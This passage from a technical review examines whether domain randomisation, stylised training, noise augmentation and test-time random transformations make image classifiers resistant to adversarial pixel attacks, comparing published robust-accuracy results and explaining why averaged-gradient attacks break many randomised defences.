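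Co and colleagues also made a pattern for each of the 1,000 classes, designed to push every photograph towards that class. Most of these patterns sent between 50% and 70% of photographs to the chosen class. The mixture network was slightly harder to fool this way than the other two. A pattern aimed at "police van" worked on 41% of photographs for the mixture network, 55% for the ordinary network and 68% for the stylised one.

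### Patterns made on another network

Stylised training helped more when the attacker had to make the pattern on a different network. Co and colleagues report a fooling rate, which is the share of photographs the network misclassifies with the pattern added. The rate includes photographs the network would have misclassified anyway, so the table begins with each network's error rate on clean photographs. VGG19 and DenseNet121 are ordinary ImageNet networks with different designs.

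| Pattern made on | Ordinary network | Stylised-only network | Mixture network |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pattern | 23.9% | 39.8% | 25.4% |
| Ordinary network | 92.5% | 48.3% | 63.3% |
| Stylised-only network | 56.5% | 92.4% | 69.9% |
| Mixture network | 86.9% | 70.0% | 91.7% |
| VGG19 | 50.1% | 44.6% | 38.7% |
| DenseNet121 | 66.0% | 49.9% | 51.1% |

When the pattern made on the ordinary network was added to photographs, that network misclassified 92.5% of them and the stylised network misclassified 48.3%. The stylised network already misclassified about 40% without any pattern, so the attack raised its error rate by only 8.5 percentage points. A pattern made on the stylised network raised the ordinary network's error rate by almost 33 points.

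The mixture is more relevant to practical use, because its accuracy on clean photographs is only 1.5 points below the ordinary network's. With the pattern made on VGG19, it classified 61.3% of photographs correctly, compared with 49.9% for the ordinary network. With the pattern made on DenseNet121, the figures were 48.9% and 34.0%. Training on random styles therefore made the network more resistant to attackers who had only an ordinary network to work with.

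An attacker can remove much of this protection by choosing a better network on which to make the pattern. The pattern made on the mixture fooled the stylised network on 70.0% of photographs and the ordinary one on 86.9%. It also fooled VGG19 and DenseNet121 more often than the pattern made on the ordinary network did. Geirhos and colleagues have published the weights of their networks, so this attack requires no secret information.

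Further training on ordinary photographs also removes most of the protection. The most accurate network Geirhos and colleagues tested was trained on the mixture and then on ordinary photographs alone. The pattern made on the ordinary network fooled it 81.9% of the time, up from 63.3% before this extra training. Engineers often fine-tune a network on real images as a last step, so they could easily remove the protection by accident.

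Co and colleagues suggested combining the ordinary, stylised and mixture networks by averaging their predicted probabilities. The combination was correct on 76.02% of clean photographs and 20.37% under the worst pattern. However, they had made each pattern using only one network. An attacker who knew about the combination could follow the gradient of the average instead, which would probably lower the 20.37%.

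### Forty-eight networks and a very small budget

In *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, Gavrikov and Keuper (2024) made the broadest comparison of random training methods on ImageNet. They attacked 48 ResNet-50 networks, each trained differently, with 40 steps of PGD. They set the attack budget at 0.5/255 because networks without adversarial training fail so easily that the standard budgets would have shown little difference between them.

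Several of the training methods, including AugMix, alter images at random. DeepAugment runs each photograph through an image-processing network with randomly altered weights, which produces strange colours and textures. Noise training adds random noise to the photographs. NoisyMix blends images and adds noise to both the images and the classifier's internal features. The last column below shows each network's robust accuracy divided by its accuracy without an attack.

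| Training | Accuracy without attack | Robust accuracy at 0.5/255 | Share kept under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (baseline) | 76.15% | 18.39% | 24% |
| Stylised only | 60.18% | 12.33% | 20% |
| Stylised and ordinary | 74.59% | 22.47% | 30% |
| AugMix | 77.53% | 30.96% | 40% |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 75.80% | 40.40% | 53% |
| Noise training | 67.22% | 48.27% | 72% |
| NoisyMix | 77.05% | 50.70% | 66% |
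| Best adversarially trained | 72.04% | 66.39% | 92% |

The stylised-only network had the highest shape bias of the 48 and the lowest robust accuracy. Its low accuracy on clean photographs explains only part of its low robust accuracy, since it also kept a smaller share of its correct answers under attack than the baseline did. Adding ordinary photographs to the training data raised robust accuracy to four points above the baseline.

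The methods that add noise did much better than those that change style, most likely because noise, like the attack, changes every pixel value by a small amount. The most impressive, NoisyMix, nearly tripled the baseline's robust accuracy and was slightly more accurate on clean photographs. Noise training alone kept a larger share of its correct answers under attack, but its accuracy on clean photographs was nine points lower.

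Not every random change helped. A network trained on simulated lens blur scored 16.08%, below the baseline. PixMix, which is excellent against many kinds of image damage, reached only about 23%. Across all 48 networks, Gavrikov and Keuper found that robust accuracy under PGD did not correlate with most of their other tests, so good results on damaged photographs are a poor guide to resistance to attack.

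### How much the gains are worth

A budget of 0.5/255 lets the attacker change each pixel value by up to half a level on the scale from 0 to 255. This is one sixteenth of the usual budget for CIFAR-10 and one eighth of that for ImageNet. Ordinary image files store only whole levels, so a change this small exists only in the numbers that software passes to the network. Attacks within this budget still cut the ordinary network's accuracy from 76% to 18%.

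The attack was probably not as strong as it could have been, either. Gavrikov and Keuper give a step size of 2/255, four times the budget. Each step therefore overshoots the permitted range, and the projection pulls every value back to one edge or the other, so the attack tries only these two extremes. Smaller steps might have found more damaging changes, and the true robust accuracies could be somewhat lower than those in the table.

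A training method can greatly improve robustness at a tiny attack budget without improving it at a normal one. For very small changes, the loss rises by roughly ε times the sum of the absolute values of the gradient entries, as in the FGSM calculation. If a training method halved every entry, the attacker would need a budget of 1/255 to do the damage that 0.5/255 did before. The network would score far better than the baseline in Gavrikov and Keuper's test, but an attacker with the standard 4/255 would still have four times the budget needed.

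Results for related methods suggest that NoisyMix would fail at larger budgets. Yoo and Yoon's five random training methods gave almost no protection at 2/255, and Zhang and colleagues' noise training gave none at about 8/255. These were different networks, so the results do not prove that NoisyMix would fail, but it would have to be very different from the related methods to resist attacks at those budgets.

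Gavrikov and Keuper's collection includes networks adversarially trained with very small L2 budgets, which offer another way to judge the gains. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, changing every value of a 224 by 224 colour image by half a level (0.5/255) produces a perturbation with an L2 size of about 0.76.

| Adversarial training, L2 budget | Accuracy without attack | Robust accuracy at 0.5/255 |
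|---|---|---|
| 0 (no attack) | 75.81% | 18.88% |
| 0.01 | 75.67% | 30.56% |
| 0.03 | 75.77% | 40.05% |
| 0.05 | 75.58% | 46.86% |
| 0.1 | 74.79% | 53.76% |

Adversarial training with changes of size 0.03, about a twenty-fifth of 0.76, gave almost exactly the same two accuracies as DeepAugment with AugMix. Training with changes of size 0.01 matched AugMix's robust accuracy. By this measure, the random methods work as well as very mild adversarial training.

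The random methods also help with noise, blur and other common damage to photographs, which this comparison leaves out. On damaged photographs, DeepAugment with AugMix scored 59.53% and NoisyMix 54.23%, compared with 41.12% for the baseline and 42.13% for adversarial training with a budget of 0.03. The adversarially trained network that best resisted attacks scored only 38.82%. An engineer who worries mainly about dirty lenses and bad weather would do better with random training, and would also get a little resistance to tiny pixel changes.

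### Other differences between the networks

The augmentations can't be credited with all of each gain, because the networks come from different teams and differ in other ways. Geirhos and colleagues started from weights already trained on ImageNet, then trained for 60 epochs on the stylised photographs or for 45 epochs on the mixture, which is twice as large. The AugMix network was trained for 180 epochs. Besides showing the network more varied images, AugMix and NoisyMix penalise it for giving different predictions for different versions of the same photograph.

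The general training recipe can matter as much as any of these methods. One of the 48 networks is the second version of the ResNet-50 distributed with torchvision, a widely used software library. Its robust accuracy was 39.90%, more than double the baseline's and almost equal to that of DeepAugment with AugMix. Such recipes usually combine longer training, softened labels and their own random image changes, so it is hard to tell which part is responsible for the gain.

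Longer training alone seems to do little. Doubling PixMix's training from 90 to 180 epochs raised its robust accuracy from 22.28% to 23.02%. One set of networks in the collection isolates the effect of altered textures quite well, and it comes from a study that is more favourable to augmentation.

### Training on shape and texture together

In *Shape-Texture Debiased Neural Network Training*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2020) argued that a network needs both texture, to tell a lemon from an orange, and shape, to tell a lion from a tabby cat. They transferred styles between pairs of ImageNet photographs, producing images such as a chimpanzee with the texture of a lemon. They made new combinations throughout training, so their method is closer to domain randomisation than Stylized-ImageNet is.

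Their main change was to the labels. A picture with the shape of class s and the texture of class t received the label

0.8 · s + 0.2 · t

so the network learned to call the example 80% chimpanzee and 20% lemon. For comparison, they trained other networks on the same kind of pictures with labels that followed only the shape or only the texture.

With the combined labels, ResNet-50's accuracy rose from 76.4% to 76.9% on ordinary photographs and from 17.1% to 27.4% under an FGSM attack with a budget of 16/255. The gain was larger for the bigger ResNet-152, whose accuracy under attack rose from 25.2% to 39.6%. The 16/255 budget is four times the standard one for ImageNet, so these results look much stronger than those at 0.5/255.

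However, FGSM's single step of 16 levels is a poor way to find a damaging change. Gavrikov and Keuper tested most of the same ResNet-50 networks with PGD, so the two attacks can be compared.

| Training | FGSM, 16/255 | PGD, 0.5/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 17.1% | 18.39% |
| Stylised only | 5.6% | 12.33% |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 18.8% | 40.40% |
| Shape and texture labels | 27.4% | 25.99% |

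For the ordinary network, 40-step PGD at 0.5/255 reduced accuracy about as much as single-step FGSM at 16/255. A robust accuracy of 27.4% under FGSM at 16/255 is therefore no evidence that the network would keep any accuracy under a multi-step attack of that size. The ranking of the methods also depends on the attack. DeepAugment with AugMix more than doubled the baseline's accuracy under PGD but improved it by less than two percentage points under FGSM.

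Li and colleagues also list a network trained with CutMix, which pastes part of one photograph into another, and MoEx, which swaps the mean and standard deviation of features between images. It scored 41.0% under FGSM, the highest in their ResNet-50 comparison, but made about as many errors on damaged photographs as the ordinary network. A network could score this well without being robust if its gradient at the original image pointed in a direction that didn't help the attack, and only a stronger attack could show whether that happened here.

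Still, some of the improvement from altered textures remains under PGD. In Gavrikov and Keuper's test, the network with combined labels scored 25.99% and the one with shape labels 25.18%, compared with 18.39% for the baseline. The network with texture labels scored 16.83%. All three networks trained on the same kind of repainted pictures, so variety in the images was not enough, and they gained resistance only when the labels gave texture little importance. The gain of seven or eight points is modest, but it is the best evidence that randomising texture itself makes a network slightly harder to attack.

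### Newer networks and AutoAttack

ResNet-50 dates from 2015, and many later classifiers are vision transformers. Gavrikov and Keuper repeated their analysis on ViT-B/16 transformers and found results consistent with those for ResNet-50. Hoak, Li and McDaniel presented a wider retest, *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness*, at a workshop in October 2025. They ran AutoAttack on 144 ImageNet networks, including transformers, older convolutional networks and hybrids of the two. They used budgets of 0.25/255, 0.5/255 and 1/255, the largest of which is a quarter of the standard budget for ImageNet.

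They compared each network's robust accuracy with its results on 105 other tests. One group of these tests measures accuracy on ordinary, damaged, repainted and otherwise altered pictures, the kind of accuracy that random training usually improves. The average score on this group explained 19% of the variation in robust accuracy between networks when the attacker's budget was 0.25/255, 7% at 0.5/255, and only 2% at 1/255, which could easily be chance. The connection between coping with altered pictures and resisting attacks thus faded long before the budget reached a normal size.

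A few individual tests did better, and those that measure shape bias remained among the strongest predictors at 1/255. Hoak and colleagues took this as a sign that networks which classify by shape will be more robust. But their collection includes adversarially trained networks, and adversarial training increases both shape bias and robustness. Chen and colleagues found that it raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 22% to 70% without any stylised images. A few such networks could create the correlation even if shape bias did nothing to stop attacks.

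Gavrikov and Keuper found no significant correlation between shape bias and robust accuracy among networks without adversarial training. In adversarially trained networks, shape bias rose with the training budget, from 37% at 0.5/255 to 72% at 8/255, but robust accuracy peaked at 66.39% for a budget of 1/255 and then fell to 52.57% at 8/255. The fall mostly reflects lower accuracy on clean photographs. The network trained at 8/255 classified 54.53% of these correctly, and the attack lowered that by only about two points.

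## Randomising the input during training and at test time

The systems in the previous two sections changed images at random only during training. Some systems also do this at test time, so that an attacker can't know which version of an image the network will process. These defences often looked strong in their designers' tests, but most failed once attackers averaged over the randomness. Domain randomisation also weakens them, because the better a network learns to ignore a set of random changes, the less those changes protect it at test time.

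### A filter with new random weights at every step

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Network Randomization*, wanted the benefits of domain randomisation without needing a simulator that can change how its scenes look. They worked mainly with agents, programs that learn by trial and error to play a game or control a robot. They placed one small convolution layer in front of the agent's network. This filter replaces each colour value in the image with a weighted sum of the 27 red, green and blue values of the pixel and its eight neighbours. They drew new weights from a normal distribution at every training step, but left the images unaltered one time in ten because training only on filtered images is harder.

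The filter uses the same weights across the whole image, so two patches of the same colour still match afterwards, and the edge between a dog and a lawn stays in place. The colours and fine texture change. The filter can also swap light and dark, because some weights are negative. Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1 and the weights on red, green and blue are 0.2, −0.9 and 0.1, with no weight on neighbouring pixels. A black pixel stays at 0 and a white one becomes −0.6, which is darker than black.

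Training also penalises the network for reacting to the filter:

total loss = loss on the task + β · ‖h(filtered image) − h(original image)‖²

Here h is the output of the network's second-to-last layer, and β is a small weight (0.002 in the experiments). The penalty is zero only when the filter makes no difference to that output. The filter stays in place after training, when the agent draws ten sets of filter weights for each image and averages its decisions over the ten filtered versions.

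Lee and colleagues compared the random filter with ordinary domain randomisation in DeepMind Lab, a 3D maze game. Agents trained with one style of walls and floors scored 55.4 in mazes with new styles. Training on 16 combinations of styles raised the score to 218.3, and training on one style with the filter raised it to 358.2. In a simulated robot task, the filter also worked better than training on 25 combinations of table and block colours. But 16 or 25 combinations is a very narrow range for domain randomisation. Tobin and colleagues found that accuracy fell markedly with fewer than 1,000 textures.

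### Dark dogs and bright cats

Lee and colleagues also tried the filter on a ResNet-18 image classifier that had to tell dogs from cats. The 10,047 training photographs showed only bright dogs and dark cats. The 5,738 test photographs showed dark dogs and bright cats, so a network that relied on brightness would get them wrong.

| Random change during training | Accuracy on the reversed photographs |
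|---|---|
| None | 40.3% |
| Coloured boxes pasted over the image | 41.2% |
| Colour jitter | 43.5% |
| Inverting all pixel values half the time | 47.1% |
| Conversion to grey (not random) | 70.9% |
| Random filter | 84.4% |

The ordinary network scored below the roughly 50% expected from guessing, so it had clearly learned the misleading clue. Colour jitter barely helped, probably because it changes brightness, contrast and saturation by at most half in either direction, which usually leaves a white dog brighter than a black cat. Inversion, which swaps light and dark, was not enough either, averaging only 47.1% and varying widely between runs. Converting the images to grey keeps most of the difference in brightness but still helped a great deal, which suggests that much of the clue lay in the animals' colours. The random filter disrupts both colour and brightness.

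Xu, Liu and colleagues (2020) developed a similar filter for classifiers, RandConv, in *Robust and Generalizable Visual Representation Learning via Random Convolutions*. They also draw the filter's width at random, from 1, 3, 5 or 7 pixels. A one-pixel filter changes only the colours, while a wider one also scrambles any detail smaller than itself. On drawings of ImageNet objects, an AlexNet trained this way scored 18.09%, compared with 10.28% for ordinary training and 17.62% for training on Stylized-ImageNet. Its shape bias rose from 25.36% to 48.24%. *Progressive Random Convolutions for Single Domain Generalization* (2023) argues that a single random filter gives too little variety, and replaces it with a block of operations that also varies contrast.

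The dogs-and-cats test was not an adversarial attack. The reversal was large, but it was the same for every photograph and did not depend on the network's weaknesses. Xu and colleagues left resistance to attacks for future work, and Lee and colleagues tested it only on their agents.

### A one-step attack on game-playing agents

The attack was FGSM with a budget of 0.01, or about 2.5/255 if pixel values run from 0 to 1. It changed each image to make the agent's preferred action less likely. The figures are the percentage of levels completed for CoinRun, a game in which the agent must reach a coin, and scores for DeepMind Lab.

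| Task | Ordinary agent, no attack | Ordinary agent, FGSM | Random-filter agent, no attack | Random-filter agent, FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun, trained on one level | 100 | 61.5 | 100 | 88.0 |
| CoinRun, trained on 500 levels | 96.2 | 77.4 | 99.6 | 84.4 |
| DeepMind Lab | 352.5 | 163.5 | 368.0 | 184.0 |

The filter made a large difference only in the simplest task. With 500 levels, the attack reduced the ordinary agent's success rate by 19.5% and the random-filter agent's by 15.3%. In DeepMind Lab, the reductions were 53.6% and 50.0%.

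These figures can't be converted into a classifier's robust accuracy, because an agent makes hundreds of decisions in a game. It can recover from some wrong moves, but at other points a single one may end the game. FGSM is also a weak attack, as the comparison with PGD on Li and colleagues' shape-and-texture networks showed.

A more serious problem is that the random filter also runs at test time. Lee and colleagues do not specify which filter weights the attacker used to compute the gradient. If they differed from the ones the agent then used, the gradient may have pointed in a direction that had little effect on the agent. The agent would then look robust even if other changes within the same budget would have fooled it.

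Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, found this kind of error in many published defences. Of the nine they examined that claimed to resist white-box attacks, seven gave attackers misleading or useless gradients. With better attacks, they broke six of the seven completely and one partially. One of the broken defences switches off some of a network's internal units at random. Its designers, like Lee and colleagues, had tested it with a single gradient step. Athalye and colleagues took many steps, averaging ten gradients at each, and cut its accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0% at a budget of 0.031 (about 8/255).

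They also list signs that an attack is failing for the wrong reason. For instance, a one-step attack may do more damage than a many-step one, an attack that doesn't use gradients may beat one that does, or a larger budget may not increase the damage. Lee and colleagues tested one attack at one budget, so their results can't show any of these signs.

### Expectation over transformation

The averaging method is called expectation over transformation, or EOT. The attacker accepts that the defence will transform the image in some unknown way, and looks for a change δ that does damage on average. With t for a random transformation, the attacker solves

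maximise over δ: the average, over t, of L(t(x + δ), y), with no entry of δ larger than ε

The gradient of an average equals the average of the gradients, so the attacker can estimate it by drawing m transformations and computing a gradient gⱼ through each:

gradient of the average loss ≈ (g₁ + g₂ + … + gₘ) / m

The attacker draws new transformations at each step and uses this average in place of the single gradient in ordinary PGD.

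Suppose five random draws give gradients of +0.30, −0.10, +0.20, −0.40 and +0.25 for one pixel value. Their average is +0.05, so raising the value does slightly more harm than lowering it. An attacker who used only one of these draws would move the value the wrong way two times in five. Averaging over m draws takes m gradient computations, but the attacker only needs a good estimate, not every possible transformation. Attackers also use this method to make printed objects that fool a camera from many angles.

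### Random resizing and padding

*Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) proposed one of the simplest test-time defences. It enlarges a 299 by 299 pixel photograph to a random size of up to 330 pixels, then places it at a random position in a 331 by 331 frame and fills the rest with black. This gives 12,528 possible versions of each photograph. The network needs no new training. The test used only photographs that the network classified correctly without the defence, and with the defence it still classified between 97% and 99% of them correctly.

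The defence worked well against attackers who ignored the random step. The Carlini–Wagner attack cut the accuracy of an undefended Inception-v3 network to 0%, but with the defence the network classified 96.9% of the same attacked images correctly. FGSM is a weaker attack, but the resizing disrupted it less, and the defended network's accuracy was 52.4% at FGSM's largest perturbation budget. Xie and colleagues explained that a many-step attack fits its changes closely to one network, so slightly shifting or enlarging the image spoils them. Combined with an adversarially trained network, the defence came second among 107 teams in a 2017 competition.

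They also tested attackers who knew about the defence and prepared for a fixed set of sizes and positions. The strongest of these attacks reduced Inception-v3's accuracy to 32.8%. They wrote that an attack on all 12,528 versions was "computationally impossible", but Athalye and colleagues did not need one. They drew new versions at each step and averaged over them, which lowered accuracy from 32.8% to 0.0% with a perturbation budget of 0.031. Athalye and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the network misclassified the image in all ten trials.

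The attack also works without averaging at each step. Gao, Shumailov and colleagues repeated it with one random version per step in *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, presented at NeurIPS in 2022. It succeeded on every image after 200 steps, whereas the version with averaging had used 1,000 steps and 30 draws at each. They also tested a defence that rotates each photograph by a random angle of up to 90 degrees either way. Fifty PGD steps with one draw each fooled it every time, as did ten steps with five draws each. Running many steps has a similar effect to averaging, because each step corrects some of the errors of earlier ones, and these defences weren't random enough to prevent that.

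### The Barrage of Random Transforms

In 2019 Raff and colleagues published a defence with far more randomness, the Barrage of Random Transforms (BaRT). It picks several transformations from a large pool that includes noise, blur, colour changes and cropping, gives each a random strength and applies them in random order. The network trains on images altered in the same way. BaRT combines something close to Sehwag and colleagues' 24-transformation training with random changes at test time. Raff and colleagues reported that its robust accuracy was 24 times that of adversarial training.

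Their attack had a weakness in how it computed gradients. Some of the transformations, such as JPEG compression, have no useful gradient, so the attack used gradients from small networks trained to imitate the transformations. Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022), in *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*, rebuilt BaRT and compared this method with other ways of getting a gradient. They used Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, with a budget of 16/255, 40 PGD steps and averaging.

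| How the attacker computed gradients | Nearly all BaRT transformations | Only those with exact gradients |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 88.10% | 87.43% |
| Through imitation networks | 52.32% | 65.28% |
| As if the transformations did nothing | 36.49% | 41.25% |
| Exactly, wherever possible | 25.24% | 26.06% |

The attacker did better by ignoring the transformations when computing gradients than by using the imitation networks. One reason is that these networks could move information by fewer than 11 pixels, while cropping a 224-pixel image can shift its contents much further.

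Sitawarin and colleagues then tried to build the best defence of this kind. They assembled 33 transformations, replaced those without gradients with smooth substitutes, and used an automatic search to choose the strengths that gave the highest robust accuracy. They also improved the attack, because ordinary PGD makes slow progress when gradients vary so much between random draws. Their version averages the network's raw class scores over the draws before computing the loss, gives more weight to gradients that bypass some of the network's layers, and combines each gradient with several running averages of earlier ones.

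| Attack on the tuned defence | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Imagenette, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.12% | 89.04% |
| AutoAttack with averaging | 61.13% | 85.46% |
| Ordinary PGD with averaging | 33.83% | 70.79% |
| Improved attack | 29.91% | 6.34% |

Ordinary PGD with averaging left accuracy at 70.79% on Imagenette, over ten times the accuracy left by the stronger attack. AutoAttack, the standard test for the RobustBench leaderboard, was even more misleading. It usually stops attacking an image after the first misclassification, but a randomised classifier may misclassify an image once by chance and classify it correctly the next time. Accuracy kept falling for more than 1,000 steps of the improved attack, so a 20- or 40-step test of a random defence can easily be too short.

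The defence did better on CIFAR-10, where it kept 29.91% accuracy under attack. *Game Theoretic Mixed Experts for Combinational Adversarial Machine Learning* (2022) gives a similar figure, 29%, for BaRT on CIFAR-10 against an attack designed for it, and describes BaRT as one of the few defences to have withstood such attacks. Some of this resistance may be real, though a stronger attack could lower it, as happened on Imagenette. The defence also reduced accuracy without an attack, from 95.10% for an ordinary network to 81.12%. Adversarial training without test-time randomness reached 46.89% under attack on CIFAR-10, with almost the same clean accuracy as the defence, and 37.10% under attack on Imagenette.

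Combining the two approaches didn't help either. When Sitawarin and colleagues adversarially trained the random defence, it scored 41.30% on CIFAR-10 and 8.68% on Imagenette. The attack used to generate the training examples ran for only 50 steps, too few to find the most damaging changes.

### The conflict between invariance and protection

Gao and colleagues give a more general reason to expect such failures. A random defence applies a randomly chosen transformation to each input, and it can hinder an attacker only if that choice affects the network's output. But designers want the network to be invariant, meaning that its output is the same whichever transformation the defence applies, because otherwise it makes mistakes on ordinary images too. They usually achieve this by training on transformed images, as domain randomisation does, and this training weakens the defence.

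The limiting case shows this exactly. Let f(x) be the network's scores for image x, and suppose that training has succeeded perfectly, so that

f(t(x)) = f(x) for every transformation t and every image x

If f is invariant to the random transformation t on every image, then f(t(x + δ)) = f(x + δ) for any attacked image x + δ. The defended network therefore has the same scores, loss and gradients as the undefended one on every image an attacker could make. An attacker can ignore the random step and run ordinary PGD on the undefended network, and any adversarial example this finds will also fool the defended network under every draw of t. The two networks therefore have exactly the same robust accuracy.

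The undefended network in this argument is the trained network with the random step switched off, so it keeps any resistance to attack it gained from training on random changes. The argument rules out only an additional benefit from randomness at test time.

For networks that are only partly invariant, Gao and colleagues worked out a small example. Each input is a single number, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 and centred on +1 for one class and −1 for the other. The best classifier goes by the sign of the number. The defence adds a random amount that averages 1, which shifts the inputs so that the sign becomes a poor guide. Retraining moves the classifier's threshold from 0 to 1 to correct for the shift, and a majority vote over many draws then removes the remaining randomness. If the attacker may move the input by 0.5 and the defence's random amount has a standard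 deviation of 1, their formulas give these results:

| Classifier | Correct without attack | Correct under attack | Share kept under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 84.1% | 69.1% | 82.2% |
| Random shift, no retraining | 71.1% | 60.9% | 85.7% |
| Random shift, retrained | 76.0% | 63.8% | 83.9% |
| Retrained, with majority vote | 84.1% | 69.1% | 82.2% |

Gao and colleagues measure robustness as the share of correct answers that survive the attack (last column). This share rises when the defence is added and falls again as retraining and voting restore accuracy. They prove that, in this setting, the share and accuracy always move in opposite directions. The middle column shows robust accuracy as usually defined, which counts every input. The random shift lowered both this and accuracy without an attack. The share of correct answers that survived rose only because the classifier had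 fewer correct answers before the attack.

Their experiments with real networks followed the same pattern. They applied up to six BaRT transformations to Imagenette photographs and attacked a ResNet-34 with a budget of 8/255. Before the network had trained on transformed images, the defence stopped many attacks but also reduced the network's accuracy. Training on such images raised accuracy above 90%, but the attack's success rate rose to nearly 100%. With high levels of random noise instead of BaRT, targeted attacks, which aim for a particular wrong class, almost never worked before the network had trained on noisy images but worked much more often afterwards.

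The same reasoning applies to Lee and colleagues' agents, which were trained with a direct penalty for reacting to the random filter. If the penalty worked perfectly, the filter gave no protection at test time and any real resistance to FGSM came from training. If it worked only partly, misleading gradients may account for some of the apparent resistance. Running many-step PGD with averaged gradients, once with the filter on and once with it off, would distinguish these possibilities.

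This conflict does not affect randomised smoothing, which also uses random noise at test time. The classifier takes a vote over many noisy copies of an image, and a large enough majority proves that no change below a certain L2 size can alter the result. A ResNet-50 that combines this with adversarial training has a certified accuracy of 56% on ImageNet for changes of L2 size 0.5. The guarantee covers only small changes, since a change of that size spread evenly over a 224 by 224 colour image moves each value by about a third of a level on the 0 to 255 scale.

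### Attackers with few queries and filters trained to disagree

Test-time randomness can still slow down an attacker who sees only the network's outputs. Such an attacker tries changes to the image and keeps those that lower the score for the right class, so random variation in the scores leads to wrong choices. The attacker can again overcome this by averaging, but that takes more queries. In a CIFAR-10 test in *Random Logit Scaling* (2026), an attack that used up to ten queries for each estimate succeeded on almost 80% of images against a defence that adds random noise to the input. The paper's own defence, which randomly rescales the network's output scores, held up better, and a wider range of scales forced the attacker to use more queries. That protection depends on limiting how many queries an attacker can make.

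Guesmi and Shafique (2025), in *DRIFT*, tried to make test-time randomness withstand white-box attacks. They first retested BaRT on four ImageNet networks at the standard 4/255 budget, with averaging, and found robust accuracies between 0% and 11.23%. They attribute these low accuracies to what they call gradient consensus, in which different random transformations give gradients that point in similar directions, so one change to the image works against all of them. They measure this consensus by the squared cosine of the angle between two gradients, which is 1 when they lie along the same line and 0 when they are at right angles.

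Guesmi and Shafique's defence passes each image through a small filter chosen at random from a set of four. The filters resemble Lee and colleagues' filter, but their weights are learned. Training includes attacked images and rewards the filters for giving correct predictions with gradients that differ from one filter to another. Under PGD and AutoAttack with averaging, the four networks tested kept between 48% and 57% accuracy. When Guesmi and Shafique removed the reward for differing gradients, accuracy under PGD fell below 10% on every network, so randomness alone gave little protection.

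The 48% to 57% may still be too high. The attack ran for 40 steps, while Sitawarin and colleagues needed over 1,000 against random transformations, and AutoAttack had made their defence look much more robust than it was. Two filters can have different gradients near a photograph only if they also lead to different predictions on some nearby images, because identical predictions on all of them would give identical gradients. A longer attack could search for a nearby image that fools the classifier under all four filters.

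## Classifiers trained on rendered or generated images

Domain randomisation began with rendered scenes, but most of the networks discussed so far were trained on photographs. The most direct test would be to train two classifiers in the same renderer, one on randomised scenes and one on fixed ones, then attack both with PGD or adversarial patches (patterns an attacker places in the scene). Nobody seems to have published such a test. The closest experiments lack either a pixel attack or a comparison network trained without randomisation. In these experiments, classifiers trained on rendered or generated images remained easy to fool, but it is unclear whether randomisation made them any harder to fool.

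### Errors inside the randomised distribution

A network can still make errors inside the randomised distribution even if that distribution covers the real world, which *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection* (2026) gives as the aim of domain randomisation. In *Adversarial examples within the training distribution*, Madan, Pfister and colleagues (2021) used a renderer to search for such errors. They made about half a million images of 3D models from 11 categories. For each image, they randomised the camera's position, direction, tilt and field of view, and the position, direction, size and colour of one to four lights. They gave every object the same plain material and kept the background fixed, so they did not randomise texture.

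Each attack started from a scene that the network classified correctly. The search program drew a batch of slightly different camera settings, rendered the scene with each and checked the network's predictions. If all the predictions were correct, the program moved towards the settings that had most reduced the probability of the correct class and drew another batch, for up to 15 rounds. It used only the network's outputs and kept the camera settings within the ranges used in training. Madan and colleagues had also tried following gradients through the renderer, but this worked poorly with so few settings to adjust, much as Engstrom and colleagues found for rotations.

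The table shows how often the search found an error and the average change it needed, as a percentage of the settings' range.

| Network | Accuracy on random scenes | Errors found by moving the camera | Average camera change | Errors found by changing the lights | Average light change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 75% | 71% | 1.83% | 42% | 6.52% |
| ResNet-18, pretrained | 76% | 58% | 1.79% | 36% | 5.36% |
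| Network designed to ignore shifts | 80% | 53% | 2.22% | 25% | 6.72% |
| Vision transformer | 58% | 85% | 1.34% | 65% | 4.63% |

The first ResNet-18 misclassified a quarter of random scenes even without a search, so it is unsurprising that errors exist. It is more worrying that they were so close to scenes the network classified correctly. They also occurred across the whole range of camera positions, not just in awkward views. However, the experiments don't show how many errors the randomisation prevented, because no network was trained on a fixed camera and fixed lights for comparison.

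Madan and colleagues used a simpler problem to test whether training on more random examples would remove the errors. Each input was a list of numbers, all between −10 and 10 for one class and all between 20 and 40 for the other. Networks classified over 99% of random inputs correctly, but the search found a misclassified input near almost every correctly classified one until the training set became very large. Increasing the length of the list from 20 numbers to 100 raised the amount of training data needed for robustness almost a hundredfold. With 500 numbers, even 10 million examples were not enough.

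Random draws leave such gaps because they rarely come near the boundary between the classes. If 100 numbers are drawn uniformly between −10 and 10, their average is almost always between −2 and 2. A search can push them all towards 10 without leaving the class, and training included hardly any examples there. The rendered scenes had between 21 and 54 settings, depending on the number of lights, so they may have similar gaps.

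Adding 20,000 of the errors to 100,000 training examples did not help, and Madan and colleagues concluded that existing defences are insufficient. But they added one fixed batch, and adversarial training, which searches for new errors at every step, might have done better.

### Images from a diffusion model

Engineers can also get varied training images from a diffusion model, a network that turns random noise into a picture matching a written prompt. In *Is Synthetic Data all We Need?*, Singh, Navaratnam and colleagues (2024) attacked several classifiers that other teams had trained on such pictures. One was a ResNet-50 trained on 1.2 million images from Stable Diffusion. Each prompt named an ImageNet class, its broader category and one of 365 kinds of place, for example a beagle, a dog, and a library. This varies the background much as domain randomisation does, but gives less control over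 lighting and texture.

The attack was 20 steps of PGD with a budget of 1/255, a quarter of the standard budget for ImageNet. All the networks were tested on real photographs. CLIP networks learn to match pictures with captions.

| Network | Training images | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under PGD | Share kept under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Photographs | 80.12% | 16.71% | 20.85% |
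| ResNet-50 | Generated, varied places | 42.89% | 1.27% | 2.96% |
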